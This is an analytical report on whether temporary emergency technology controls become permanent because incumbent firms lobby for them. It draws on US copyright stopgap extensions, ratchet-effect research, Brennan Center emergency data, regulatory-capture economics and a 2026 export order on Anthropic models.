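# How temporary emergency technology controls become permanent, and whether incumbent lobbying is the cause

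## The claim and what its terms mean

An emergency technology control is a legal restriction on making, selling, sharing or using a technology that a government adopts quickly to meet a stated danger. Governments usually present such controls as temporary, yet some last for decades. Stopgap laws can also become lasting policy without an emergency, as happened with US copyright. In September 1962, *Public Law 87-668* (1962) extended to the end of 1965 every copyright whose second and final term would have expired before then. Congress meant the extension to bridge the gap until it had rewritten copyright law as a whole. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's timeline *1950 - 1997*, it was the first of nine such acts, and the series ended only when President Gerald Ford signed a general revision in October 1976 that made longer terms permanent.

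A common explanation for histories like this is that temporary controls become permanent because established firms profit from them and lobby to keep them. This seems plausible, and the record industry did back the last of the copyright stopgaps. But the explanation combines several claims, and evidence for one does little to support the others. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complained that writers on regulation often treat a plausible story of industry influence as a proven one.

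In this report, a control is temporary if its text, its legal basis or its makers' stated purpose implies that it will end. An incumbent is a firm already established in the market that the control affects.

Scholars differ on how broadly to define lobbying. *Advancing the Empirical Research on Lobbying* (de Figueiredo and Richter, 2013) defines it as the private transfer of information between interest groups and politicians, their staffs and their agents, which excludes campaign contributions, advertising aimed at voters, and bribes. *Empirical Models of Lobbying* (Bombardini and Trebbi, 2019) includes influence that businesses gain through contributions or offers of employment, and counts efforts to retain a policy as well as efforts to adopt or amend one. The broader definition suits temporary controls better, because the claim is that firms want to keep them, but the narrower one is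 closer to the best US data, which come from a 1995 law that requires lobbyists to report their clients, fees and the bills they work on.

Entrenchment is the process by which a temporary control becomes hard to remove. *Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (Levinson and Sachs, 2015) defines a policy as entrenched when something stops the political system from acting on what a present majority wants. A law that has merely lasted does not qualify. Laws against homicide, for example, endure because voters still want them. The obstacle to change can be formal, such as a rule that only a supermajority may repeal the law, or functional, such as an interest group that the policy itself created. If incumbent lobbying is what makes a temporary control permanent, the entrenchment is functional. A control with an end date is, if anything, the reverse of formally entrenched, because it lapses unless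 its supporters act to keep it.

### What makes a control temporary

Controls earn the label "temporary" on quite different grounds, and the useful thing to ask about each is what happens if everyone does nothing.

Some temporary controls have a sunset clause, a provision that ends them on a fixed date unless they are renewed. Legislators sometimes choose an early date on purpose. In 1962 a House committee cut two years from the extension in a proposed copyright resolution because it thought a longer one might weaken the incentive to finish the general revision of copyright law. IP Mall's *Renewal Term Extensions under the 1909 Copyright Act* reproduces the committee's reasoning.

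Other controls rest on powers that officials may use only while a declared emergency is in force. A US national emergency ends on its anniversary unless the president publishes a continuation notice, so a control that depends on one also ends if no one acts. But the notice is short and requires no vote in Congress.

An interim final rule stays in force if the agency does nothing. US agencies ordinarily publish a proposed rule, collect public comments and only then issue a final rule. An interim final rule takes effect at once, and the agency considers comments afterwards. The rule is provisional in that the agency expects to review it, but US law sets no general deadline for the review. Until the review happens, firms must obey the restriction as they would a final rule.

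The weakest ground for calling a control temporary is a promise with no legal force, as when an official describes the control as short-term or its wording leaves room for an end without fixing one. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent a letter to Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, telling it that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to two of them, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to 凤凰网科技's *美商务部长警告信曝光* (2026), a Chinese report on a copy of the letter obtained by Bloomberg, the requirement applied until further notice.

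Promises of this kind may also be insincere. In *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism*, the economic historian Robert Higgs (2009) cites another historian's judgement on the Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1933, a US farm-support law. According to that historian, its drafters presented it as an emergency measure to overcome objections in Congress but always intended it as the basis of long-term policy.

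These differences matter for the lobbying explanation. Inertia alone may explain why an interim rule is still in force after ten years. But a control with a one-year sunset clause lasts that long only if somebody repeatedly acts to keep it, so it is fair to ask who pressed them to do so.

### How a temporary control becomes permanent

The most direct way for a temporary control to become permanent is for lawmakers to write it into permanent law. In 1971 Congress gave sound recordings federal copyright protection on a trial basis, covering only recordings released before 1975, and in 1974 it removed the end date. The Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *1974/12/31 S3976 Copyright Legislation* (1974), the White House file on that change, records that Congress had made the protection temporary to allow time to consider its effects.

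Repeatedly renewing a temporary control can have much the same effect as making it permanent, without anyone deciding to do so. Each copyright stopgap covered only the next few years, and none settled how long the older copyrights should last.

A control can also formally end but leave a residue, meaning a practice, institution or market position that developed under it and remains. Higgs gives the example of the Emergency Fleet Corporation, which the US government created to build merchant ships during the First World War. It kept building them after the armistice and, under a 1920 law, became a government-owned shipping line.

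The Anthropic order could prove to be a small case of the same thing. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) dates the order to 12 June and the company's announcement that it had been lifted to 30 June. Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted it after reviewing the national security concerns. If developers made a habit of clearing their strongest models with officials, that habit would be a residue of the order.

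Residue is the easiest form of permanence to overclaim, though, because almost every law leaves some trace. A control that ended on time should count as ended, even if it left a filing routine behind.

### The argument in five premises

Spelled out, the argument that incumbent lobbying makes temporary controls permanent, and will do so for AI, runs as follows.

1. Persistence: emergency technology controls often outlast the emergency.
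2. Gain: a control gives some incumbents rents that they would lose at its end. (A rent is profit that a firm earns only because a rule shields it from competition or cost.)
3. Lobbying: those firms press for the control's extension.
4. Cause: that pressure, and not something else, explains the extension.
5. Transfer: rules on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, share these conditions.

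The conclusion is that lobbying by incumbents will tend to make temporary frontier AI controls permanent.

The first four premises must all be true of the same control. A restriction that lasted forty years with no firm supporting it is evidence that controls persist, and a profitable restriction that ended on schedule is evidence that firms gain from controls. Neither shows that lobbying makes controls permanent, though many such cases together can look like a lot of evidence.

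Whether temporary technology controls tend to persist is mostly a question of how many lasted and how many lapsed. Writers remember the ones that lasted, while those that lapsed on schedule leave little to study. Evidence about government in general does not settle the question either. *Endogenous Ratcheting* (Novak, 2025) discusses the evidence for a ratchet effect, the tendency of government powers to grow in a crisis and shrink only partly afterwards, but it measures that growth by the size of the public sector. A government can keep a larger budget after a crisis and still drop its technology controls, or cut its budget and keep the controls.

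Gain is the easiest premise to establish, perhaps too easy. Carpenter and Moss quote the economist Roger Noll's warning that every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners is almost certain to find some. Firms that dislike a rule may also gain from it. In the United States, a federal law can displace state laws on the same subject, a power lawyers call preemption. A company that found a federal control tiresome might still want to keep it if ending it would subject the company to dozens of different state regimes.

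US disclosure records make it fairly easy to show that a firm lobbied on a given bill, but they do not identify the legislators its lobbyists approached. The records also suggest that established firms do most of the lobbying. De Figueiredo and Richter report that corporations and trade associations account for over 84% of federal lobbying expenditure. Only about a tenth of publicly traded firms lobby on their own behalf, and a firm that lobbies in one year has a 92% chance of doing so the next. So if a control has benefited some large firms, there is a good chance that they already have lobbyists in Washington when it comes up for renewal.

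Transfer could fail even if the other four premises were true of every older case. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (Egan 2026) describes the June order as an “unprecedented” use of export controls, which makes older cases a weaker guide to it. The order also fell on an incumbent. Anthropic said it had to disable both models for all its customers because the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including its own employees. The company was therefore unlikely to collect any rents from those eighteen days.

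### Why cause is the hardest premise to show

The cause premise is that the control would have ended if the firms had not lobbied. Bombardini and Trebbi say the central difficulty in the field is working out which policy the government would have chosen without the firm's influence. They add that a firm often lobbies to block a change. When it succeeds, the law stays the same, so researchers have no change to observe.

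Temporary controls are a slightly better subject than most for studying influence, because each renewal produces a dated decision, often with a vote and stated reasons. That record helps establish who wanted what, but not whose wishes affected the outcome.

Rules also persist for other reasons. Carpenter and Moss list inertia, broad public support, and American institutions that make any policy change difficult (two chambers, the filibuster, the presidential veto). Their example of a hasty inference concerns US limits on cotton dust in workplaces. The economist W. Kip Viscusi observed that the large firms had stopped asking for changes once they complied with the standard, and presumed that the cost of compliance now kept newcomers out of the industry. He may be right, but we would expect the same behavior if the firms had spent the money and moved on to other concerns. Carpenter and Moss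 think the diagnosis needs far more evidence.

De Figueiredo and Richter find growing agreement among researchers that lobbyists approach allies and undecided legislators, and leave committed opponents alone. An ally who meets a firm's lobbyist and then votes for the firm's bill might have voted for it anyway, so a simple correlation between meetings and votes will tend to exaggerate the meetings' effect.

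Researchers try to get around such problems by looking for outside shocks. One study that de Figueiredo and Richter describe followed lobbyists who had once worked for a senator and found that their revenue fell by 23% when the senator left office. This is good evidence that clients pay for connections, but not that the connections change laws.

The cause premise is weaker than the charge of regulatory capture, which means that a regulator or legislature has come to serve the industry it is meant to oversee. To prove capture, Carpenter and Moss require an account of the public interest that critics could in principle refute, a shift of policy away from it and towards the industry, and deliberate industry action that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift. The cause premise needs only something like the last of these. Firms might well lobby successfully to extend a control that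 leaves the public better off. But the evidence for industry action is usually the weakest part of a case for capture. *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (Carpenter 2013) notes that generations of scholars have correlated agency decisions with industry wishes. Few have ruled out that the industry's interest and the public's simply coincided.

A firm's support for a measure does little to prove that the firm caused it, as the ninth copyright stopgap, in 1974, shows. On 23 December lawyers for the Recording Industry Association of America wrote to the White House urging the president to sign the bill, which also contained the permanent protection against record piracy that the association wanted. Both houses of Congress had passed the bill five days earlier, so the letter cannot have affected the vote, though the association had supported the bill before then and may have won votes. But the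 Librarian of Congress also urged the president to sign, arguing separately that it was unfair to let copyrights expire while a revision that would lengthen them was making progress. The Justice and Commerce departments agreed, and the Senate had voted 70 to 1 in favour. Crediting the industry with the extension would require evidence that it had produced this agreement, which a letter of support does not provide.

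Comparing controls is more informative than studying any single archive. If controls last about as long whether or not a firm profits from them, lobbying probably explains little of their duration. The same is true if firms lobby hard for an extension and the control still ends on time. Lobbying is a more likely cause if renewals tend to succeed where incumbents are organised and fail where they are absent or indifferent, provided that the danger, the public mood and the agency in charge are roughly similar.

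## Whether emergency powers shrink back when the emergency ends

Most of the evidence on whether emergency measures last concerns emergency government in general, not technology controls. Scholars have studied how much governments spend and how much authority they keep after a war, and the Brennan Center, a US policy institute, lists the national emergencies that presidents have declared since 1979. This evidence can at least help us judge whether emergency measures normally last, or last rarely enough to need a special explanation such as lobbying.

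### The ratchet and the displacement effect

The best-known account of the ratchet effect is Robert Higgs's *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), a history of the growth of US government in the twentieth century. Higgs divides each crisis into five stages. Government at first grows at its normal rate. When the crisis comes, it expands suddenly, and it then stays large until the danger passes. It then shrinks, but reverses only part of the expansion. Finally, it grows at roughly its old rate again, from a higher level than it would have reached without the crisis.

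Government also grows in quiet times, so its size after a crisis has to be compared with what it would have been without one. Suppose a government of size 100 is growing by 2% a year. After ten years without a crisis it would reach about 122. If a war pushes it to 200 and it then falls back to 130 by the tenth year, the ratchet accounts for only 8 of the extra 30. Higgs also requires the gap to last for a long time, so a brief departure from the trend doesn't count as a ratchet.

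Higgs cares more about the scope of government authority than about budgets. Buying steel for tanks at the market price only increases government spending, but deciding which factories may have steel is a new kind of power. He thinks governments use such powers in a crisis partly because orders hide costs that would be visible if the government raised taxes instead.

Higgs, the best-known defender of the ratchet, attributes the incomplete retrenchment more to ideology than to resistance from incumbents. People who live under wartime controls find that the predicted disasters did not happen, and some of them do well out of the new system, so they come to tolerate powers they once feared. Higgs sees some merit in the explanation that the new agencies and their clients resist cuts, which is close to the lobbying explanation, but finds it insufficient. It does not account for changes in how courts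 read the Constitution, for example, and he doubts that a narrow privilege would survive if politicians could win votes by attacking it.

A similar idea had appeared in British public finance a generation earlier. Peacock and Wiseman (1961), in *The Growth of Public Expenditure in the United Kingdom*, found that government spending rose in steps, from 9% of gross national product in 1890 to 37% in 1955. The share was about 13% in 1910, 26% in 1920, 30% in 1938 and 40% in 1950. They argue that in settled times voters want more public services than they are willing to pay for, and the level of tax they consider tolerable limits spending. A major war raises that level, and it stays higher afterward because it is "harder to get the saddle on the horse than to keep it ...". Peacock and Wiseman call this the displacement effect.

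War also exposes problems that governments had ignored, which Peacock and Wiseman call the inspection effect. Wartime bombing made the state replace voluntary hospital services, and they trace the National Health Service partly to this change. To check whether war costs alone explained the steps in government spending, they removed war-related costs and then peacetime defence as well, and the steps remained.

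*The Growth in Government Expenditure and National Income* does not treat permanent rises in spending after wars as inevitable, and its figures include a counterexample. The British government's spending share was 11% before the Napoleonic Wars, 29% in 1814, and 11% again by 1841. Governments of the time knew that wars could push spending up permanently and worked to prevent it. So a state can shrink back after a crisis, although Britain took about a quarter of a century to do so and had politicians who agreed that government should be cheap.

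### What the tests on spending found

Economists have mostly tested these ideas on spending, because spending comes in long annual series. The most awkward result for Higgs comes from an early study, *Are There Ratchets in the Growth of Federal Government Spending?* (Holcombe 1993), which examined US federal spending since 1800. Spending appears to ratchet up at the Civil War, both world wars and the Great Depression. Holcombe then accounted for war-related spending and for serial correlation, the tendency of one year's figure to resemble the last, which can make a passing jump look lasting. After that, only the First World War and the Depression still showed up clearly, even though the Second World War was a far larger mobilization than the First. Both remaining ratchets were closely associated with a general acceleration of federal growth early in the century, and Holcombe thinks that acceleration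 is what needs explaining.

Later work gives the idea more support. Henry and Olekalns (2010), in *Peacock and Wiseman's displacement hypothesis*, used British data going back to 1836 and found four structural breaks, meaning points at which the ratio of spending to national output abruptly changed its behavior. Only two of the four coincide with major social upheavals. Hercowitz and Strawczynski (2004), in *Cyclical Ratcheting in Government Spending*, studied the mostly rich countries of the OECD from 1975 to 1998. Spending rose as a share of output in recessions and only partly fell back in expansions. This is a kind of ratchet, but ordinary recessions can produce it without a declared emergency.

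In *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect* (2008), a post on the History News Network, Higgs complains that economists who run such tests treat his hypothesis as being only about spending. The legacies he has in mind are institutional and ideological. His example is the generation of lawyers and academics who served in the War Department and similar bodies during the Second World War, went home with new contacts and beliefs, and shaped US foreign policy for decades.

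Higgs has a point, since budgets are a poor guide to controls. Holcombe concedes a related point in a later article on the 1920s, where he says the idea that US government hardly grew in the nineteenth century becomes doubtful once regulation counts as government. But if the real ratchet consists of attitudes and acquaintances, as Higgs argues, it is hard to say what evidence would count against it.

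### Posner and Vermeule's objection

In *Accommodating Emergencies*, the legal scholars Posner and Vermeule (2003) doubt that there is a ratchet. They discuss whether US courts should defer to the president in a crisis, as the Bush administration wanted after the September 11, 2001 attacks. Opponents of deference had warned that the president would keep the extra power after the crisis ended.

The ratchet theory holds that emergency powers rise in a crisis and do not fall back afterward. Posner and Vermeule find no good explanation of what would let powers rise but stop them from falling. The theory also makes the odd assumption that people keep consenting to temporary measures without foreseeing that the measures will stick. Posner and Vermeule concede that the US executive has grown, but they attribute this to long-term technological and demographic change. They add that individual rights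 have also expanded over time, which the theory ignores.

The American Interest's *War Stories* (2006) argues that US wartime restrictions have become milder from one war to the next. Lincoln authorized military trials for antiwar agitators, and in the Second World War the government detained Japanese Americans en masse. After September 11, according to the essay, it rounded up fewer than five thousand people, all of them foreigners, and released them within weeks, though the essay acknowledges that José Padilla spent years in military detention without trial. This is decent evidence that restrictions at the height of each war have become milder, but weaker evidence of how much power the government kept afterward, which is what the ratchet is about.

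Others have proposed mechanisms that could keep emergency powers from shrinking back. Bradley (2013), in the *Duke Law Journal Online*, describes two: a government may use the crisis opportunistically to enlarge its power, and a decision made under pressure may become a precedent that distorts the law in normal times. Higgs's proposed mechanism is ideology. Posner and Vermeule could reply that attitudes can drift back, and Higgs himself allowed that a crisis might provoke a reaction against government. He left it to historians to determine which effect had been stronger.

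The objection has less force for technology controls, because the law itself can keep them in place, as when an interim rule stays until somebody removes it. Lobbying by incumbents would be another way to keep them in place. Posner and Vermeule do not deny that crises cause lasting changes. In *Emergencies and Political Change* (2004), a reply to the legal scholar Mark Tushnet, they credit the Great Depression with social security, labor regulation and the administrative state, and argue that such changes are often good. If voters kept those institutions because they liked them, the institutions could have lasted without anything blocking their repeal.

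### How many declared emergencies are still running

The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 declarations from November 1979 to January 2026. Based on the statuses it listed in June 2026, 47 were clearly still in effect and 37 had ended or lapsed. The status of the other seven was unclear, mostly because the list shows neither a termination nor a renewal. Of the 47 still in effect, 24 were more than ten years old and 12 were more than twenty. The oldest is the emergency over Iranian government property that President Carter declared in 1979.

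Many of the 91 emergencies are too recent to show whether they will last. Of the 41 that presidents declared more than twenty years before that June, 12 (about three in ten) were still running, 28 had ended and one was unclear. Those 12 had continued even though each needed a new notice every year.

That figure could be too low, because some emergencies ended only when others replaced them. President Clinton ended a 1990 emergency over chemical and biological weapons in 1994 by replacing it with a broader one on weapons of mass destruction, which is still in force. The figure could also be too high, because an emergency can outlast the restrictions made under it. In 2014 President Obama ended the substantive provisions of a 2003 emergency protecting Iraqi property but left the emergency in place, and the president renewed it in May 2026.

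The bigger difficulty is that most of these emergencies were declared to impose sanctions. The Brennan Center marks only seven of the 91 as not involving the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law that lets a president block foreign property and transactions after declaring an emergency. Sanctions can last because the foreign government often goes on doing what provoked them, lifting them can look like a concession, and much of the cost falls on foreigners who cannot vote. Technology controls are more likely to hurt companies at home, which can complain.

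The seven exceptions are too few to give a rate, and their outcomes varied. Three are still in effect: one on ships and Cuba from 1996, one that followed the September 11 attacks, and one on Russian-affiliated ships from 2022. The emergency over wages after Hurricane Katrina lasted less than two months. Congress ended the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023, after three years. President Biden ended the 2019 emergency at the southern border in 2021, and President Trump reinstated it four years later. Nobody seems to have renewed or ended the 2009 influenza pandemic emergency.

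The list does support a modest version of the premise that emergency powers persist. Most of the old emergencies ended, but emergencies often last for decades when they are easy to renew and few people at home object, and this can happen even when no firm profits from them.

### Why famous survivors cannot give a rate

The Brennan Center's list is useful because it records each emergency when a president declares it, whatever happens later. Lists of long-lived technology controls are usually made by finding old controls and tracing their origins. This produces selection bias, because whether a control is listed depends on how long it lasted, which is the outcome being studied.

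Suppose governments adopted 100 temporary controls and ten of them lasted forty years. A writer who knows all ten survivors, but only two of the 90 that ended, would conclude that five in six temporary controls become permanent, when the true figure is one in ten. Adding more famous survivors to such a list would make the estimate worse.

The same bias affects the search for causes. If firms lobbied to keep all ten survivors, a study of only those controls would make lobbying look decisive, even if firms had lobbied just as hard for many of the 90 that ended. Testing the lobbying explanation therefore requires studying the controls that ended as well as the ones that lasted.

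## How a control creates firms that want to keep it

National emergencies can last for decades without any firm profiting from them. So anyone who blames lobbying for the survival of a technology control has to explain how firms come to want it kept, and why they press harder than the people it hurts. Economists have offered several explanations since the 1960s. Most explain why firms lobby, which is easier than explaining why an extension passes.

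### A few large winners and many small losers

The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that people who share an interest often do nothing to advance it, because each of them will benefit whether or not they helped to pay. A small group can get around this problem if one member's own share of the benefit exceeds the whole cost, since that member will pay even if nobody else does. Olson thought this explained why business has so many lobbies. Most industries have few enough firms to organise fairly easily, while consumers number in the millions.

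Suppose a technology control is about to expire and Congress is considering a three-year extension. Four firms each gain $50 million a year from the control. The technology's 100 million users together lose $250 million a year, mostly through higher prices.

| | Each firm gains | Each user loses | All four firms gain | All users lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | $50 million | $2.50 | $200 million | $250 million |
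| Three-year extension | $150 million | $7.50 | $600 million | $750 million |

Suppose a lobbying campaign would cost $20 million and raise the chance of an extension from 50% to 70%. That increase is worth a fifth of $150 million, or $30 million, to each firm, so any one of the four would pay for the whole campaign. For a user, an hour spent reading about the control and writing to a member of Congress would probably be worth more than $7.50, and one letter would hardly change the odds. So the firms lobby and the users don't, even though the users lose more in total than the firms gain.

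This depends heavily on how the losses are spread. A manufacturer that bought a tenth of everything sold under the control would lose $75 million over the three years and would have good reason to hire its own lobbyists.

### Why firms prefer restrictions to cash

The economist George Stigler took from Olson the idea that a compact group of producers will organise better than its customers (ProMarket, 2021). In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler argued that industries usually acquire the regulation that governs them, and that it works mainly for their benefit. He allowed that governments sometimes impose rules on an unwilling industry, but considered this exceptional.

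Stigler also argued that an industry with political power would want restrictions rather than money, because a subsidy attracts new firms that take a share of it, while a licence or quota keeps them out. His example was the US quota on imported oil, which the government justified by national defence. Stigler put its cost at $5 billion a year or more and thought $2.5 billion in cash would have pleased the industry just as well. If defence had been the real aim, a tariff would have been cheaper, because the Treasury would have kept the proceeds. Any emergency control can be examined in the same way, by asking whether the danger requires that form of restriction or whether the form mostly shuts out competitors.

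Stigler's statistics gave his thesis only weak support. He tested whether US states licensed an occupation earlier where it was larger and more urban. Across eleven occupations, only nine of the 22 estimated effects were statistically significant, though all nine were in the direction he expected, and he conceded that the results were not robust. His result for veterinarians does support the point about concentrated losers. They were the only occupation in the sample with a well-defined set of customers, livestock farmers, and states with many livestock relative to their rural population licensed them later.

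A critic writing in ProMarket fifty years after the article lists overclaiming first among its weaknesses. The economist Sam Peltzman defends a milder version of its argument, described in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). He argues that a rule can improve health or safety on balance and still favour established firms, because they can absorb its fixed costs more easily. His examples are the US drug approval process and the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010, whose costs drove many smaller banks out of business.

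Firms can profit even from a rule that raises their own costs. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares such rules with predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells at a loss to drive out competitors and may never recover the money. A mandatory product standard can shut out rivals at almost no cost to the firm that wants it and raise that firm's profits at once.

A firm can profit from a control that raises the market price by more than it raises the firm's own average cost. Suppose a testing rule adds $2 to a large firm's cost per unit and $5 to its smaller rivals' cost, and the price rises by $4. If its sales hold up, the large firm makes $2 more on each unit, while the small firms make $1 less. The large firm may complain sincerely about the burden of testing and still be worse off if the rule ends.

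Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz (1984) argue in *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation* that if a rule could not plausibly raise rivals' costs, we can rule out the theory that firms sought it for that reason. Showing that a rule does raise rivals' costs doesn't prove the theory, because the rule may also correct a real problem and benefit both the firms and the public.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

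Firms rarely argue for a control by saying that it makes them money. In the 1970s the economist Bruce Yandle reviewed proposed regulations for a White House council. He expected businesses to oppose them, but found that some industry representatives were afraid he would succeed in getting rid of costly rules. He explained this with a story about laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists support such laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers support them because they close their legal competitors for a day. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Yandle argued that many regulations rest on an alliance of this kind.

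Sixteen years later, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle argued that regulations need both groups' support to last, because moral appeals alone do not move politicians and money alone is hard to defend in public. He also stressed that the commercial side cares about details. Bootleggers, for example, would back a ban on Sunday sales but not a ban on Sunday drinking. His best case is the 1977 US Clean Air Act, which required new coal-fired power plants to install scrubbers, devices that remove sulphur from exhaust gases, even if the plants burned low-sulphur coal. Both the producers of high-sulphur coal and most environmental groups celebrated.

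Security officials can play the Baptists' part in an emergency control. For AI, the R Street Institute, a US think tank that prefers private governance of the technology, sees safety advocates as the Baptists and large developers as the bootleggers.

Yandle remarks approvingly that once you know the theory, you see bootleggers and Baptists everywhere. That should worry us. Noll warns that anyone who looks for winners will find some, and the same is true of principled defenders, so finding both tells us little about why a rule survived. The theory is more useful for explaining details that the moral argument does not require, such as requiring scrubbers on plants that burn clean coal.

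### When the gain is already in the price

Gordon Tullock noticed that many programmes designed to help an industry seem to leave it no better off, yet its members fight to keep them. In *The Transitional Gains Trap* (1975), he argues that the benefit goes to whoever is in the industry when the programme starts, and that the price of entry then rises until it has absorbed the gain.

Suppose each of the four firms holds a licence that it can sell. If buyers expect the control to last indefinitely and want a 10% return, a licence that yields $50 million a year will sell for $500 million. If Congress then ends the control, the buyer loses $500 million despite never having earned more than an ordinary 10% return.

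An original holder that never sold has the same amount at stake, since it would also lose an asset worth $500 million. The sale changes the politics because the buyer can truthfully say that it paid full price for something the government is about to destroy. But buyers would have paid only about $124 million if they had believed the control would end in three years, so the trap arises only if people stop believing that the control is temporary.

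Taxi licences are the standard example. Kay (2004), in *Nobody wins when there are too few taxis*, argued that New York could not deregulate its cabs without wiping out the savings of owner-drivers. Phasing out the licences would not solve the problem, because few people would buy an asset that was certain to lose value. Dublin reduced the losses by giving new licences to established operators, who could sell them to newcomers. Kay calls the harm of such schemes irreversible, which seems too strong. By 1983 the United States had deregulated its airlines and loosened its controls on trucking, although regulation had long protected both industries from new competitors.

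### Why adapting to a control makes it worth more

These theories do not explain how adopting an emergency control changes what happens later, which we need to know before we can blame the original measure for a permanent one. If an industry is strong enough to have a control renewed, it was presumably strong enough to obtain it without an emergency. The control would then exist today even if the government had never adopted it as a stopgap. Coate and Morris (1995), in *Policy Persistence*, call the usual interest-group story "seriously incomplete" for this reason.

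In *Policy Persistence* (Morris and Coate, 1999), firms come to want a policy kept because they adapt to it. A firm in the model can work in either of two lines of business, one of which is the better choice only while a government policy supports it. Each move between the two costs *s*. Before the firm moves into the supported business, the policy is worth its benefit minus *s*, because the firm must pay to move. Afterward, the policy is worth its benefit plus *s*, because keeping it saves the firm the cost of moving back. The policy is therefore worth 2*s* more to the firm after it has adapted.

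In the example, suppose that each firm must first spend $30 million on laboratories, staff and redesigned products to earn the extra $50 million a year, and that undoing the changes would cost another $30 million. At the first renewal, the firms have not adapted because they expected the control to lapse. A three-year extension is therefore worth $150 million minus $30 million, or $120 million, to each. Congress extends the control because the danger is still serious, and the firms adapt. At the second renewal, another three years are worth $180 million to each firm, 50% more than at the first, because it would earn the $150 million and avoid spending $30 million to change back.

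The extension also becomes easier for a politician to grant. Coate and Morris assume a politician who cares about both the country's wealth and personal gain, so the firms must offer enough to make up for the harm the extension does.

- At the first renewal the country loses $270 million: the users' $750 million, minus the firms' $600 million, plus $120 million that the four firms spend on adapting.
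- At the second renewal it loses only $30 million, because an extension now saves the firms the $120 million cost of changing back.

A politician who would sacrifice 20 cents of the country's wealth for each dollar of personal gain would want $1.35 billion ($270 million divided by 0.2) at the first renewal, more than the $480 million that the extension is worth to the four firms together. At the second renewal the price falls to $150 million, and the firms would pay up to $720 million. If the danger had passed, the firms would therefore lose at the first renewal but win at the second. With these numbers, the same is true for any politician who would sacrifice between about 4 and 56 cents per dollar.

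This is the best version of the lobbying explanation, because the temporary control itself creates some of the demand to renew it. We can test it by checking whether controls last longer where firms have spent more on adapting to them. If adapting costs nothing, the effect should disappear.

The model makes some strong assumptions. It assumes that only the firms can lobby, and Coate and Morris say the result depends on this. If users could organise too, a control that cost them more than it gave the firms would not survive. The model also assumes that voters do not respond by electing stricter politicians. And if the firms cannot agree on how to share the cost of lobbying, each may wait for the others to pay, and the lobbying may never happen.

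Coate and Morris also partly answer Posner and Vermeule, who found it odd that people keep accepting temporary measures without foreseeing that they will become permanent. In Coate and Morris's model, politicians do foresee this, so they may refuse a control that would leave everyone better off for a few years because they cannot guarantee that their successors will end it.

There is decent evidence that adopting a policy has a lasting effect of its own. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff compared US state referendums that narrowly passed with ones that narrowly failed, which should otherwise be much alike. According to his abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023), the study drew on more than 800 policies, and passing made a policy over 40 percentage points more likely to be operating 20, 40 or even 100 years later. This method avoids the selection bias of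 studying only well-known policies that survived, but it does not show whether lobbying caused the persistence. Most laws also stay in force until somebody repeals them, so the finding is a weaker guide to controls that expire unless renewed.

### Other reasons for an extension

An agency may want to keep a control for its own reasons. Yandle came to think that regulators try to minimise their own burdens, including enforcement and trouble with legislators, and so prefer simple rules that apply to everyone. Tullock (1986) argues in *Transitional Gains and Transfers* that officials who advise on public money usually raise their own incomes in the process, and that government agencies are hard to close. The staff who run a licensing system depend on it for their jobs, but they also know more than anyone else about the danger it addresses. Their advice to renew it may be self-interested, correct,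 or both.

When legislators deadlock, a control with no end date stays in force, while one with a sunset clause should expire. But legislators who cannot agree on a permanent law may still agree on another short extension, as Congress did with copyright.

Fear of blame also favours renewal. If an official lets a control lapse and a disaster follows, the connection is easy to see. If the official keeps the control unnecessarily, some products are never developed, but few people notice. An official may therefore prefer to renew a control even when they think the danger has probably passed.

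Finally, a control may persist because the danger has not passed. This is the simplest explanation, and it is easy to overlook when a firm is visibly profiting from the control.

### How to tell whether lobbying was the cause

Several of these explanations may apply to the same control, so evidence that firms lobbied for an extension does little to show that lobbying caused it. Four questions help distinguish lobbying from the other explanations.

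1. **Timing.** Did the firms press for the extension before officials and legislators had settled their positions, and did any of those positions then move? If the agency had already asked for renewal, or the votes were already there, lobbying is a poor explanation. It also matters when the firms became supporters. If they wanted the control from the start, the case fits Stigler better. If they opposed it, adapted and then defended it, it fits Coate and Morris.

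2. **Who opposed.** An extension that nobody fought would probably have passed without lobbying. The incumbents' effort is a more likely cause if they beat organised opponents with large stakes of their own, such as rival manufacturers or big customers, and the agency was neutral.

3. **What passed against the incumbents' wishes.** If the same legislature imposed rules that these firms fought hard, their influence had limits, and a renewal they liked may have passed for other reasons. A bill that gave them the extension but rejected the details they cared about most would suggest the same.

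4. **What happened when incumbents changed sides.** If a control ended soon after the firms stopped defending it, while the danger and the agency's view stayed the same, their support had probably mattered. If it continued without them, something else was holding it up.

The last question is the most informative, but incumbents rarely change their minds for no reason. Yandle thinks new technology weakened demand for the monopoly held by AT&T, then the dominant US telephone company, partly because the fields the rules closed to AT&T came to look more profitable than the one they protected. But the same technology created openings for competitors, who also had reasons to want the monopoly ended. So even if AT&T did lose interest in its protection, that may not have been decisive.

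## Copyright: nine stopgap extensions and the 1998 Act

The copyright stopgaps are a good first test of the lobbying explanation because congressional committees usually recorded who wanted each extension and who objected. They are also an odd case, because they only kept some old songs and books from becoming free to copy. Still, the House committee that approved the first stopgap called it an "emergency measure".

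### The 56-year term

Under the Copyright Act of 1909, a copyright lasted 28 years from publication or registration, and certain people could renew it for another 28. When the copyright expired, the work entered the public domain, and anyone could copy or perform it without permission. With some exceptions, Congress intended the second term to go back to the author or the author's family, even if the author had sold the first.

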